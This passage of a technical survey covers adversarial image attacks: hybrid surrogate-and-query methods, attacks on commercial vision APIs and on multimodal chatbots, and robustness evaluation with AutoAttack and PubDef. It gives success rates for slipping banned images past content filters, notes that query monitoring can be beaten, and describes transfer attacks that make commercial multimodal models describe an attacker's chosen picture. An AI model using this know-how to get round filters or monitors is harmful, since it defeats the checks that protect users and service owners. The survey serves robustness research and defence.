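ODS-RGF does much better under an ℓ2 budget, where its targeted attacks averaged 1,285 queries and succeeded on 99.0% of images, while Square Attack averaged 11,647 queries and succeeded on 96.7%. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that an accurate gradient helps less under an ℓ∞ budget because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient's components.

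### Adjusting the surrogates from the target's answers

BASES, from *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), searches for the mix of surrogates that works best against the target. It gives each surrogate a weight, attacks the weighted ensemble and sends the resulting image to the target. If the image fails, BASES uses the target's output to adjust the weights, then makes a new image and queries again. With 20 surrogates, it has only 20 weights to adjust.

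Each query in BASES tests the result of a complete transfer attack. The method achieved over 90% success in targeted attacks with as few as three queries, but it needs a diverse set of surrogates and a lot of computation. Preparing one query took 2.4 seconds per image with four surrogates and 18 seconds with 20.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, retrained the surrogate itself. They built their attack in stages from SimBA, the older random-search attack:

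- **SimBA+** uses the size of the surrogate's gradient to decide which pixels to try.
- **SimBA++** also runs ten iterations of TI-FGSM with momentum on the surrogate, at the start and at regular intervals during the search.
- **LeBA** also trains the surrogate on the target's answers, in batches of 24.

LeBA trains the surrogate to predict how the target responds to small changes. Suppose a change Δ moves the target's probability for the true class from P to P′, and g is the gradient of the surrogate's log-probability for that class. The main training loss is the average of

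(g · Δ − γ · (log P′ − log P))²

where γ corrects for the two models' different scales. If the target's log-probability falls by 0.03 and the surrogate's gradient predicts a fall of 0.01, then with γ = 1 training makes the surrogate more sensitive to that change.

Yang and colleagues used a ResNet-152 surrogate, 1,000 ImageNet images, an ℓ2 budget and up to 10,000 queries. The average numbers of queries over successful attacks were:

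| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogate | 352 | 401 | 142 | 670 |
| SimBA, no surrogate | 875 | 874 | 423 | 1,516 |
| P-RGF | 751 | 230 | 686 | 1,380 |
| SimBA+ | 725 | 717 | 366 | 1,235 |
| SimBA++ | 296 | 187 | 166 | 555 |
| LeBA | 244 | 179 | 146 | 514 |

Most of LeBA's query savings come from the transfer attack. On Inception-v3, using the surrogate to choose pixels saves 17% of queries, adding the transfer attack saves another 59%, and training the surrogate saves 18% more. On VGG-16, Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, still slightly outperforms LeBA.

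Training the surrogate also helps on new images. After LeBA had trained the surrogate on 1,000 images, Yang and colleagues froze it and attacked 1,000 others. The attacks on Inception-v3 then averaged 151 queries, compared with 183 for the untrained surrogate.

Simply retraining the surrogate on the target's labels is less reliable. The 2019 hybrid paper tried this with AutoZOOM, and the average number of queries fell from 282 to 194 on MNIST but rose from 276 to 459 on CIFAR-10. The share of CIFAR-10 images that transferred immediately fell from 65.6% to 19.7%. Suya and colleagues suspect that the images from each search were too similar to one another to be good training data.

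### What DI, TI and PI add to a hybrid

TI-FGSM has the clearest role, because SimBA++ uses it both to create the starting image and to advance the search later. Adding TI-FGSM with momentum to SimBA+ cut the average number of queries on Inception-v3 from 725 to 296. SimBA+ has no transfer attack, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of TI-FGSM's smoothing from the effects of momentum or of using a transfer attack at all.

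In one experiment, Tashiro and colleagues started ODS-RGF from images made with SI-NI-DIM, which combines diverse inputs with scaled copies of the image and a look-ahead form of momentum. This performed about as well as TREMBA, a hybrid that trains a generator on the surrogates and then uses queries to search the generator's small input space. They did not measure the effect of diverse inputs separately.

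The 2019 hybrid paper used plain PGD but says its method should also work with momentum, diverse inputs and translation invariance. None of these papers tests PI-FGSM in a hybrid attack. Its patch-wise noise could be a useful starting point for Square Attack, which also uses uniform patches, but this is a guess.

### When the surrogate stops helping

A surrogate usually still saves queries when its architecture differs from the target's, but fewer. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, P-RGF with the ResNet-152 surrogate used 83% fewer queries than RGF on ResNet-50, 43% fewer on Inception-v3 and 17% fewer on VGG-16. Training the surrogate, as LeBA does, doesn't always make up for a poor match. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, SimBA++ averaged 337 queries and LeBA 338, although LeBA succeeded slightly more often.

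Surrogates can help even if they were not trained on the classes of the images being attacked. Tashiro and colleagues trained five surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes that did not appear in the test and used them to guide the Boundary Attack, a decision-based attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original. After 10,000 queries, the median ℓ2 distance from the original was 4.30 without surrogates, 0.98 with these surrogates and 0.57 with surrogates trained on all the classes.

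A mismatch in robustness does far more damage. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani and colleagues tested BASES and TREMBA at ε = 4, at first with only ordinary surrogates:

| Target | BASES | TREMBA | Square Attack, no surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 89.6% | 79.0% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 20.6% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 16.1% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-B | 1.4% | 1.3% | 8.9% |
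| Robust Swin-L | 1.3% | 1.3% | 8.7% |

Both hybrids beat Square Attack on the ordinary network, but Square Attack did about four to nine times as well as they did on the robust networks. Quadrupling the hybrids' query limits did not close the gap between their results on the ordinary and the robust ResNet-50.

The likely reason is that the surrogates restrict what these hybrids can try. BASES submits only images that it optimised against some mix of its surrogates, and no mix of ordinary networks behaves like a robust one. TREMBA can submit only what its generator produces. A query attack that only starts from a surrogate's image can move away from it. Starting from ordinary surrogates' images hardly helped AutoZOOM against a robust CIFAR-10 model, but it did no harm. The attack needed 2,532 queries per success, compared with 2,632 when it started from the original image.

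LeBA is an apparent exception, as it fooled an adversarially trained Inception-v3 on 98.9% of images with an average of 355 queries. But that model was trained with the 2016 method of Kurakin and colleagues, which gave little protection against iterative attacks, and Square Attack fooled it almost as often, on 98.5% of images with 388 queries. The result is therefore weak evidence about modern robust models.

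Robust surrogates restore part of the benefit. With them, BASES's success rate on the robust Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, above Square Attack's 8.7%. However, the surrogates included a robust Swin-B, a smaller version of the target from the same research group, so an attacker without such a similar model should expect a lower success rate. On the ordinary ResNet-50, switching to robust surrogates cut the success rate of BASES from 81.1% to 17.9% and that of TREMBA from 89.6% to 67.5%.

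The same trade-off appears on CIFAR-10 in the 2019 hybrid paper. With AutoZOOM, ordinary surrogates reduced queries by 77% on an ordinary target and by 4% on a robust one. Robust surrogates reduced them by 36% on the ordinary target and by 21% on the robust one.

Combining ordinary and robust surrogates did not solve the problem. Attacks made with an ensemble of three ordinary and two robust networks transferred to the ordinary target on 63.5% of images but to the robust target on only 9.5%. Suya and colleagues think the attack concentrated on the ordinary networks because they were easier to fool. They suggest trying several ensembles on the first few images and keeping the one that transfers best, which uses one query per attempt.

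## What tests on commercial vision services have shown

Most of the targets so far were models that researchers could run themselves, with known classes and full access to the scores. Commercial vision services reveal much less, but attacks on them have still succeeded. In 2018, an attack using about 200 queries per image fooled a commercial content filter. In tests from 2026, transferred images made leading commercial models describe something close to the attacker's chosen picture more than half the time, although far fewer images met a strict measure of success.

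### What a service withholds

Each feature of a service hinders some attacks more than others.

| Feature | Attacks it hinders most |
|---|---|
| Unknown classes | Targeted attacks, and surrogates trained on a different set of labels |
| Unknown resizing, cropping or compression | Transfer attacks that rely on fine noise |
| Rounded scores | SPSA and NES, and the later steps of Square Attack |
| Scores for only a few labels | Square Attack and SPSA, once a class they need drops off the list |
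| No scores | All score-based attacks |
| A price or rate limit per query | SPSA most, then Square Attack |
| Logs that the owner can inspect | All attacks that send many similar images |

Unknown classes also make success hard to define. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* gives the example of a baseball photograph sent to Amazon's image service, AWS Rekognition, which returned "Sports" with a score of 91.7%, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. None of these labels is wrong, but a test that checked only the top label would record an error.

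Rounding removes the small score differences that SPSA uses to estimate a slope. If two nearby images score 0.874 and 0.871, a service that rounds to two decimals returns 0.87 for both, and the estimated slope is zero. Square Attack has the same problem when a new square improves the attack only slightly.

Some deployed models lack these protections. Suya and colleagues give the example of an encrypted model that runs on the attacker's own hardware. The attacker can't read its weights but can query it without limit.

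### Query attacks on Clarifai and Google

In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018) attacked two Clarifai models, one that detects sexual content and one for general content moderation. Their method estimates the gradient for random groups of pixel values. It raises and lowers all the values in a group together, then assigns the measured slope to each of them. This takes two queries per group instead of two per value.

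The attack fooled the first model on 20 of 21 images (95.2%), using about 200 queries per image. Because the sample was so small, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 76%. In a separate example, the moderation model labelled a picture of a drug and a syringe "drug" with a confidence of 1.0. After 197 queries, with ε = 16, it labelled the altered picture "safe" with a confidence of 0.67.

These models were convenient targets for a score-based attack because they had a small set of categories and returned a score for each one, so the attacker could see every label and its score.

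Bhagoji and colleagues also tested score rounding as a defence on laboratory models. With scores rounded to two decimals, none of their attacks succeeded on more than 28.0% of images, whereas the iterative versions had succeeded on nearly 100% without rounding. But the researchers kept the attack's settings unchanged, so an attack designed for rounded scores might do better. Rounding also gives ordinary users less precise results.

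Google Cloud Vision was a harder target because it returns scores for only some of its labels. In their 2018 paper on NES, Ilyas and colleagues reported a successful targeted attack on it using the partial-score version of NES. The demonstration shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it works.

### Price, speed and query monitoring

The Clarifai attack made roughly 200 queries a minute and took about a minute per image. At that speed, the 10,000 queries that Square Attack may use would take 50 minutes, and a full SPSA run of 1.6 million queries would take more than five days. If a service charged $1 per 1,000 queries, Square Attack would cost up to $10 per image and SPSA up to $1,600, while a transfer attack, with its single query, would cost a tenth of a cent.

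Price and rate limits rule out the attacks that need the most queries for most purposes, but they do little against an attack that needs only 200. Monitoring for sequences of similar queries can catch both kinds. The service computes a short fingerprint of each image, designed so that similar images have similar fingerprints, and compares it with recent ones. If too many are close, the service can flag or block the account.

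Query attacks produce this pattern of many similar images. Near the end of a long run, Square Attack changes a square of 3 by 3 pixels, or 9 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. SPSA sends hundreds or thousands of slightly altered copies of one image at every step. Ordinary users also send similar images, such as frames from a video, so a strict threshold will block some legitimate queries. This kind of monitoring makes query attacks harder, but a determined attacker can defeat it.

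Monitoring queries does not help against a pure transfer attack, and a hybrid attack sends a series of similar queries only for images that fail to transfer at the first attempt.

### Transfer attacks on four cloud services

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) is a large study of transfer attacks on Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. The researchers combined nine attacks with different surrogate models and training methods to make 180 settings. They applied each setting to the same 200 photographs, which produced 36,000 adversarial images for object classification. They made another 36,000 for gender classification and tested those on every service except Google's.

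For object classification, the researchers listed by hand which of each service's labels were acceptable for each of ten ImageNet classes. They ignored labels with low scores and counted an attack as a success if no acceptable label remained. The success rate, averaged over the settings with ResNet surrogates, was 23.2% on Google, 19.3% on Baidu, 7.1% on AWS and 6.4% on Aliyun. The researchers warn against using these figures to rank the services, because the labels and score thresholds differed between services.

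Much of the rate on Google and Baidu probably comes from the services' ordinary errors. The study fitted a linear model to separate the effect of the service from that of the attack. C&W makes tiny changes that hardly transfer, yet its estimated rate is about 19% on Google and 15% on Baidu, compared with only 2% to 3% on the other two services.

The surrogates were also weak. The researchers trained them on about 500 images for each of the ten classes, in some settings from scratch. The averages are therefore closer to the results that an attacker with few resources would get by picking a method at random.

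Only some laboratory findings carried over to the services:

| Laboratory finding | Result on the services |
|---|---|
| FGSM transfers better than PGD, and PGD better than C&W | Held |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Partly held: the services returned the surrogate's wrong label for 3% to 10% of images |
| A larger ℓ∞ budget greatly improves transfer | Partly held: success depended much more on the ℓ2 size of the change |
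| Simpler surrogates transfer better | Failed: VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGG networks by about 8 points |
| Surrogates from the VGG family transfer best | Failed: no family was consistently best |
| A larger gap between the top two logits improves transfer | Failed: the gap between probabilities was a better guide |

Pretraining made the surrogates about 5% more accurate, but it lowered the success rate of untargeted attacks by 1.8 points. It also raised the rate at which services returned the same wrong label as the surrogate by 2.0 points. A more accurate surrogate is therefore not always a better substitute for a commercial model.

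The finding about ℓ2 size led the researchers to test random noise, without using gradients. They changed every pixel value by 10% of its range, up or down at random, and tried up to 1,000 patterns until one fooled the surrogate. This noise fooled Google on 39.1% of images, Baidu on 36.7%, Aliyun on 25.4% and AWS on 16.5%, far above the averages for the nine attacks.

With weak surrogates and a budget this large, the amount of noise evidently matters more than its direction. This may help explain why FGSM did better than PGD, since FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget. A test on a commercial service should therefore include random noise of the same size, or researchers may credit the attack's gradients with an effect that any strong noise would have. The study didn't test DI-FGSM, TI-FGSM or PI-FGSM, so it is unclear how they would rank on these services.

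### From open image encoders to commercial chatbots

Since 2025, much of this research has moved to multimodal models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. These models have no fixed list of classes, and their written answers contain no class scores for Square Attack or SPSA to use. But many of them process images with an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Open encoders such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, can serve as surrogates.

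*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a targeted attack of this kind called M-Attack. The attacker chooses a target picture and changes the original so that the surrogate models give the two similar embeddings. At each of 300 steps, M-Attack randomly crops 50% to 100% of the original's area and enlarges the crop to full size. It then measures how similar the crop's embeddings are to the target's on three CLIP encoders and takes a signed gradient step, as I-FGSM does.

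M-Attack's random cropping and resizing changes the image more than DI-FGSM's resizing and padding, which keeps the whole image. Cropping to half the area and resizing to the original dimensions removes half the image and enlarges the rest by about 41% in width and height. The crop is essential to M-Attack. Without it, the altered image came closest to the target picture on the surrogates but fooled the commercial models least often. I-FGSM shows the same sign of overfitting on ordinary classifiers.

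Cropping the original image mattered much more than cropping the target image. Rotation and shifting, which also hide parts of the image, worked fairly well in place of cropping, but random colour changes did not. Success on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 57% when the crops covered only 10% to 40% of the image.

### What counts as success

To measure success, Li and colleagues had the commercial model describe both the altered image and the target picture. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.3 counted as a success. With ε = 16 and 100 images, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

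The threshold of 0.3 is lenient. The instructions to GPT-4o describe ratings of 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar". On a larger set of 1,000 images, stricter thresholds gave much lower success rates:

| Threshold | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 23.4% | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

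The attack often makes GPT-4o describe something related to the target picture, but it rarely produces a nearly identical description. How close the description must be depends on the attacker's aim. Getting a banned image past a filter may require only a vague or wrong description, while planting a specific false claim requires a close match.

The measure can also understate the damage an attack does. When an earlier attack, SSA-CWA, failed to produce the target description, Gemini 2.0 gave a vague answer, such as "blurry" or "abstract", 75% of the time. An attacker who only wanted to stop the model from recognising the image might count many of these answers as successes.

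The perturbation budget matters as much as the threshold. At ε = 8, M-Attack's success rate was 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini 2.0 and 5% on Claude 3.5. At ε = 4, the rates fell to 26%, 11% and 1%.

### Averaging over several crops

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in using one random crop per step. Even when two successive crops overlapped heavily, their gradients were almost perpendicular. The surrogates are vision transformers, and a small shift changes which pixels fall into each of their patches. ResNet-50 gave much more consistent gradients.

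Their improved attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. If one crop's gradient has variance σ² and the random errors of different crops have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over K crops is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

Averaging over ten crops with a correlation of 0.1 leaves 19% of the original variance, so whether an attack uses one random draw per step or averages over many also matters for multimodal models.

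M-Attack-V2 also uses a fourth surrogate, a form of momentum and extra pictures similar to the target. These are success rates with ε = 16 and 100 pairs of images:

| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |

With two more surrogates of different types, M-Attack-V2 reached 73%, 75% and 99%. Figures on the stricter keyword test are again lower. With the four surrogates, GPT-6 Astra's description matched every keyword for the target picture in 20% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 16% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's in 48%.

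In 2025, the original M-Attack did much better on GPT models than on Claude, but a year later it did better on Claude. The two papers used different models to rate the descriptions, so their results are not exactly comparable, but the changes are so large that this probably doesn't explain them. A company's newer model is evidently not always harder to attack, and results for one version don't reliably predict results for the next.

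Zhao and colleagues report that 100 steps of M-Attack-V2 beat 500 steps of M-Attack. But M-Attack-V2 uses ten crops per step, so 100 steps take about 1,000 gradient computations on each surrogate, twice as many as M-Attack's 500. Some of the differences are also small for a test on 100 images. The full method's success rate against GPT-6 Astra is 60% in the main results and 68% in the test that removes one component at a time.

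### Larger tests and stricter thresholds

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 1,000 pairs of images and a threshold of 0.5. Its attack, IAU-FOA, matches small regions of the two images as well as their overall embeddings. In August 2026, with ε = 16, it succeeded on 81.2% of images for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 75.6% for Claude Opus 5 and between 55.7% and 61.4% for three versions of GPT-5.6. Across these five models, IAU-FOA averaged 66.7% and M-Attack-V2 averaged 41.7%.

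Transformations again made a large difference. On six slightly older commercial models, IAU-FOA's success rate rose from 67.5% to 85.5% when it varied the brightness and colour of the images. Diverse inputs and four other transformations had lower success rates, the highest being 81.8% for Admix. The brightness and colour changes use five copies of the image at each step, so some of their gain over no transformation may come from averaging.

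The attack's average success rate across the six models was 85.5% on 100 pairs of images but 75.0% on all 1,000 pairs, so the result from the smaller test was about 10 points too high.

At the strictest thresholds, even newer attacks usually fail. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), M-Attack's success rate at a threshold of 0.8 was 2.1% on GPT-5.4 and 13.2% on Claude 4.7, while the paper's own attack reached 17.7% and 30.7%. At a threshold of 0.9, the attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded on 3.8% of images for GPT-5.4 and 12.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

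*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reported higher success rates on a different task. It altered both pictures and their captions, then asked each model whether the two matched. The attack succeeded on about 73% of pairs for GPT-4.1 Nano, 35% for GPT-5 Nano and 50% for GPT-5 Mini. These rates are not comparable with the others because a yes-or-no answer is easier to change than a full description.

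### Reasoning and image cleaning as defences

Models that reason before they answer have not been much more robust. M-Attack succeeded on 35% of images against Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning and on 37% without it. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning takes place only in text, after the encoder has encoded the image incorrectly. OpenAI's o3 can reason about images directly, but M-Attack-V2 succeeded against it on 98% of images. The model sometimes detected odd marks in an image but still described the attacker's target.

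Cleaning the image first helps more, but the simplest methods have little effect. Jia and colleagues tested six cleaning methods on 100 image pairs for each of six commercial models. JPEG compression lowered IAU-FOA's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a 3 by 3 median filter lowered it to 60.5%. DISCO, a trained network that removes adversarial noise, lowered it the most, to 58.7%. Jia and colleagues did not adapt the attack to any of these methods, so an attacker who did would probably succeed more often.

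## Using both kinds of attack in a robustness evaluation

A model that withstands one attack on an image may still be vulnerable to another. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Running both transfer and query attacks usually gives a tighter bound than either alone, and differences between their results can help explain why an attack failed.

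### The worst case for each image

Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. A transfer attack fools it on 240 of these, which suggests a robust accuracy of 56%, and Square Attack fools it on 400, which suggests 40%. If both attacks succeed on 200 of the same images, together they fool the model on 240 + 400 − 200 = 440 images. That leaves 360, so robust accuracy is at most 36%.

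Nobody could work out the 36% from the two separate accuracies. If Square Attack had fooled the model on all 240 of the transfer attack's images, the combined figure would be 40%. With no overlap at all, it would be 16%. An evaluator therefore has to record the result of every attack on every image and calculate

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) · Σ min c(x, a), summing over the N images x and taking the minimum over all attacks a

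where c(x, a) is 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly under attack a, and 0 if it doesn't.

Some methods can prove a lower bound on robust accuracy. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, this bound is often far too low, especially if the network wasn't trained with such a proof in mind. One small CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at ε = 8, and attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For most models with useful accuracy, evaluators have only the upper bound from attacks.

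### When the attacks disagree

Someone with the model's weights can run both white-box and black-box attacks, so the best white-box attack should fool the model on nearly every image that a black-box attack does. If it doesn't, the cause is something about the model or the attack's settings.

| Result | Likely cause | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| A black-box attack fools the model on images where white-box attacks fail | Gradient masking, or a badly tuned white-box attack | A different loss or step size, or gradients that bypass a cleaning step |
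| Queries succeed where transfer fails | Surrogates unlike the target | Surrogates with another architecture or level of robustness |
| Transfer succeeds where queries fail | Random or rounded scores, or too few queries | Averaging repeated answers, more queries, or a label-only attack |
| White-box attacks succeed where both black-box attacks fail | Weak black-box settings, or protection that depends on secret weights | Better surrogates and more queries |

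Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned the mistakes behind earlier broken defences into a list of checks. Several of them look for the signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues describe. Evaluators should compare white-box and gradient-free attacks image by image, and try 10,000 or more random changes on each image. Other useful checks are:

| Check | What a failure suggests |
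|---|---|
| White-box attacks beat transfer from a similar model | Gradient masking |
| Doubling the iterations doesn't increase success | The attack needs more iterations |
| Attacks on a randomised model succeed once its randomness is fixed | The attack fails for some other reason |

Setting ε = 127.5 is enough to test whether an attack still fails with an unlimited budget. An attacker can then turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If a model still seems accurate at that budget, the attack must be faulty.

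For the transfer test, Carlini and colleagues suggest starting with the surrogate most like the target, such as the same network trained on the same data without the defence. They also recommend an adversarially trained surrogate and an ensemble. Several kinds are worth trying because studies disagree about which surrogates produce examples that transfer well. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer strongly from ordinary to robust models, but Djilani and colleagues found almost no such transfer on ImageNet.

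Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass all the checks, and they consider standard attacks with default settings insufficient. They want evaluators to ask why a defence might stop an attack, then design an attack that gets around it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) took this approach and broke thirteen published defences. For each defence, the researchers looked for possible weaknesses in the original paper before designing an attack. This work is hard to automate.

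### AutoAttack

AutoAttack automates as much of the testing as possible. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress slows, returning each time to the best image so far. CE stands for cross-entropy, the usual loss.
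- **Targeted APGD-DLR** makes the same kind of search with a different loss and tries nine wrong classes in turn.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that produces a misclassification.
- **Square Attack** makes up to 5,000 queries and is the only black-box member.

The second loss guards against a simple form of gradient masking. A model can multiply all its logits by 100 without changing any predicted label, but its probability for the true class may then round to 1 and the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The basic, untargeted form of the difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this:

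DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), taking the maximum over all i ≠ y

Here z_y is the true class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the true class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 7 and 4, the DLR is −3/6 = −0.5. It is still −0.5 when the logits are 1,000, 700 and 400.

Croce and Hein's results on CIFAR-10 models show why one attack isn't enough. These are accuracies at ε of about 8:

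| Defence | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

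On the standard adversarially trained model, Square Attack is the weakest of the four and adds little to the others. On the next two models, it beats APGD-CE, so an evaluator who ran only those two attacks would have reason to suspect gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), which uses SPSA as its black-box check, also reports signs of masking for feature scattering. Switching the white-box attack to the DLR loss makes it stronger than Square Attack on both models.

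On the last model, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, Square Attack beat every white-box attack. The combined result of 18.50% still overestimated the model's accuracy under attack, which fell to 7.40% when Square Attack ran from 30 random starts instead of one.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models.

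AutoAttack probably includes no transfer attack because of its design aims. Croce and Hein wanted a test that needed only modest compute and had no settings to choose, so that the result wouldn't depend on who ran it. Transfer results depend heavily on the surrogate, and no single surrogate suits every target. AutoAttack also requires the target's weights, and attacks that use those weights should normally be stronger than transfer attacks.

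### How RobustBench uses it

RobustBench tests defended models with AutoAttack at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 4 on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. To keep its results reliable, RobustBench excludes models that generally have zero gradients, have random components or run an optimisation while classifying. These rules would exclude JPEG compression, random resizing and PixelDefend, three of the defences that failed in 2018.

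RobustBench warns that a result may be unreliable if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the white-box attacks. It also accepts results from outside researchers and shows the lowest known accuracy beside AutoAttack's. These outside results can change the ranking. The highest AutoAttack score on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard is 75.28%, but a modified gradient attack reduced that model to 73.10%, just below another model's 73.71%.

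A transfer attack exposed a larger error in the evaluation of a model that adds a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network. The model's accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% once evaluators added adversarial examples generated on the original network. Transfer attacks from a surrogate this similar to the target are therefore worth running even when the evaluator has the target's weights.

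### Training against transfer from public models

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue in *PubDef* that white-box tests can be too demanding if real attackers will never obtain the weights. They say a service can keep its weights secret, return only labels, limit queries and watch for suspicious sequences, but none of this stops someone from using a public model to make an adversarial image and submitting it. They therefore consider an attacker who can use any public model but can't train one or run a query attack.

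The PubDef defence trains a classifier on ordinary images and on adversarial examples made in advance from a few public models. These examples don't depend on the classifier being trained, so developers can reuse them. PubDef's developers estimate that 50 rounds of training take about half as long as standard adversarial training.

The choice of public models matters more than their number. Sitawarin and colleagues used one model from each of up to four groups: ordinary models, models trained against ℓ∞ changes, models trained against ℓ₂ changes, and models trained to handle corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the ℓ₂ or the corruption group lowered accuracy under attack by about 30 points. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point.

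They tested PubDef with 11 attacks on each of the 24 models and reported accuracy under the most successful of the 264 combinations:

| Model | CIFAR-10: no attack | Best transfer attack | ImageNet: no attack | Best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

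PubDef resists these attacks much better than adversarial training does and loses very little accuracy on ordinary images. It also works against surrogates and attacks that weren't used in its training, although they lower its accuracy on ImageNet by 7.6 points. For a service that faces only this kind of attacker, these results are a strong reason to measure robustness to transfer attacks separately and to train against them.

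There are several good replies. The most serious is that the protection disappears when the attacker has more access. PGD with the model's weights reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%, and Square Attack does nearly as much damage with 1,000 queries. Sitawarin and colleagues propose adding random noise to each query to counter this. Their CIFAR-10 results, with the larger of two noise levels, were:

| Model | No attack | Square, 100 queries | Square, 1,000 queries |
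|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| Adversarially trained, with noise | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef, with noise | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

The noise makes PubDef slightly more robust than the adversarially trained model, but removes most of PubDef's advantage on ordinary images. An attacker could weaken this protection by averaging the model's answers to repeated queries, though a strict query limit would make that harder. Croce and Hein average 20 answers per update when they run Square Attack on randomised models.

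The reported accuracies also aren't worst cases for each image, because Sitawarin and colleagues found the single combination of surrogate and attack that worked best on average. Their attacker may submit more than one image, so someone who tried several combinations on the same photograph could succeed more often than the table shows.

Secrecy is also a risky basis for a defence. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may keep some secrets, but only if the owner can easily replace them and attackers can't extract them with queries. Weights are a poor choice of secret because a leak could force the owner to retrain the model. Sitawarin and colleagues limit PubDef to models that stay on the owner's servers, and acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate.

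Adversarial training avoids this dependence on secrecy, and it now reduces ordinary accuracy less than it used to. Croce and colleagues list an ImageNet model with 78.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 59.7% under AutoAttack. That model is a large Swin-L transformer, while PubDef used a much smaller ResNet-50, so their results aren't directly comparable. *VanillaBench* finds that the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models has narrowed but remains substantial.

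PubDef is therefore reasonable as one layer of protection for a hosted model with good query monitoring, but its accuracy under transfer attacks shouldn't be treated as its robust accuracy in general.

### A protocol for an owner with the weights

An owner can attack the model directly and make as many queries as the computing budget allows. The following order puts the most informative tests first:

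1. Decide which attackers matter and what they can access. Choose the budgets before testing, for example ε = 4, 8 and 16 for ImageNet-sized images, and measure accuracy without an attack.
2. Run AutoAttack on the complete system, including any resizing or cleaning. If the system has random components, average the gradients and scores over repeated runs. If it has a step with no useful gradient, use an approximation in the white-box attacks.
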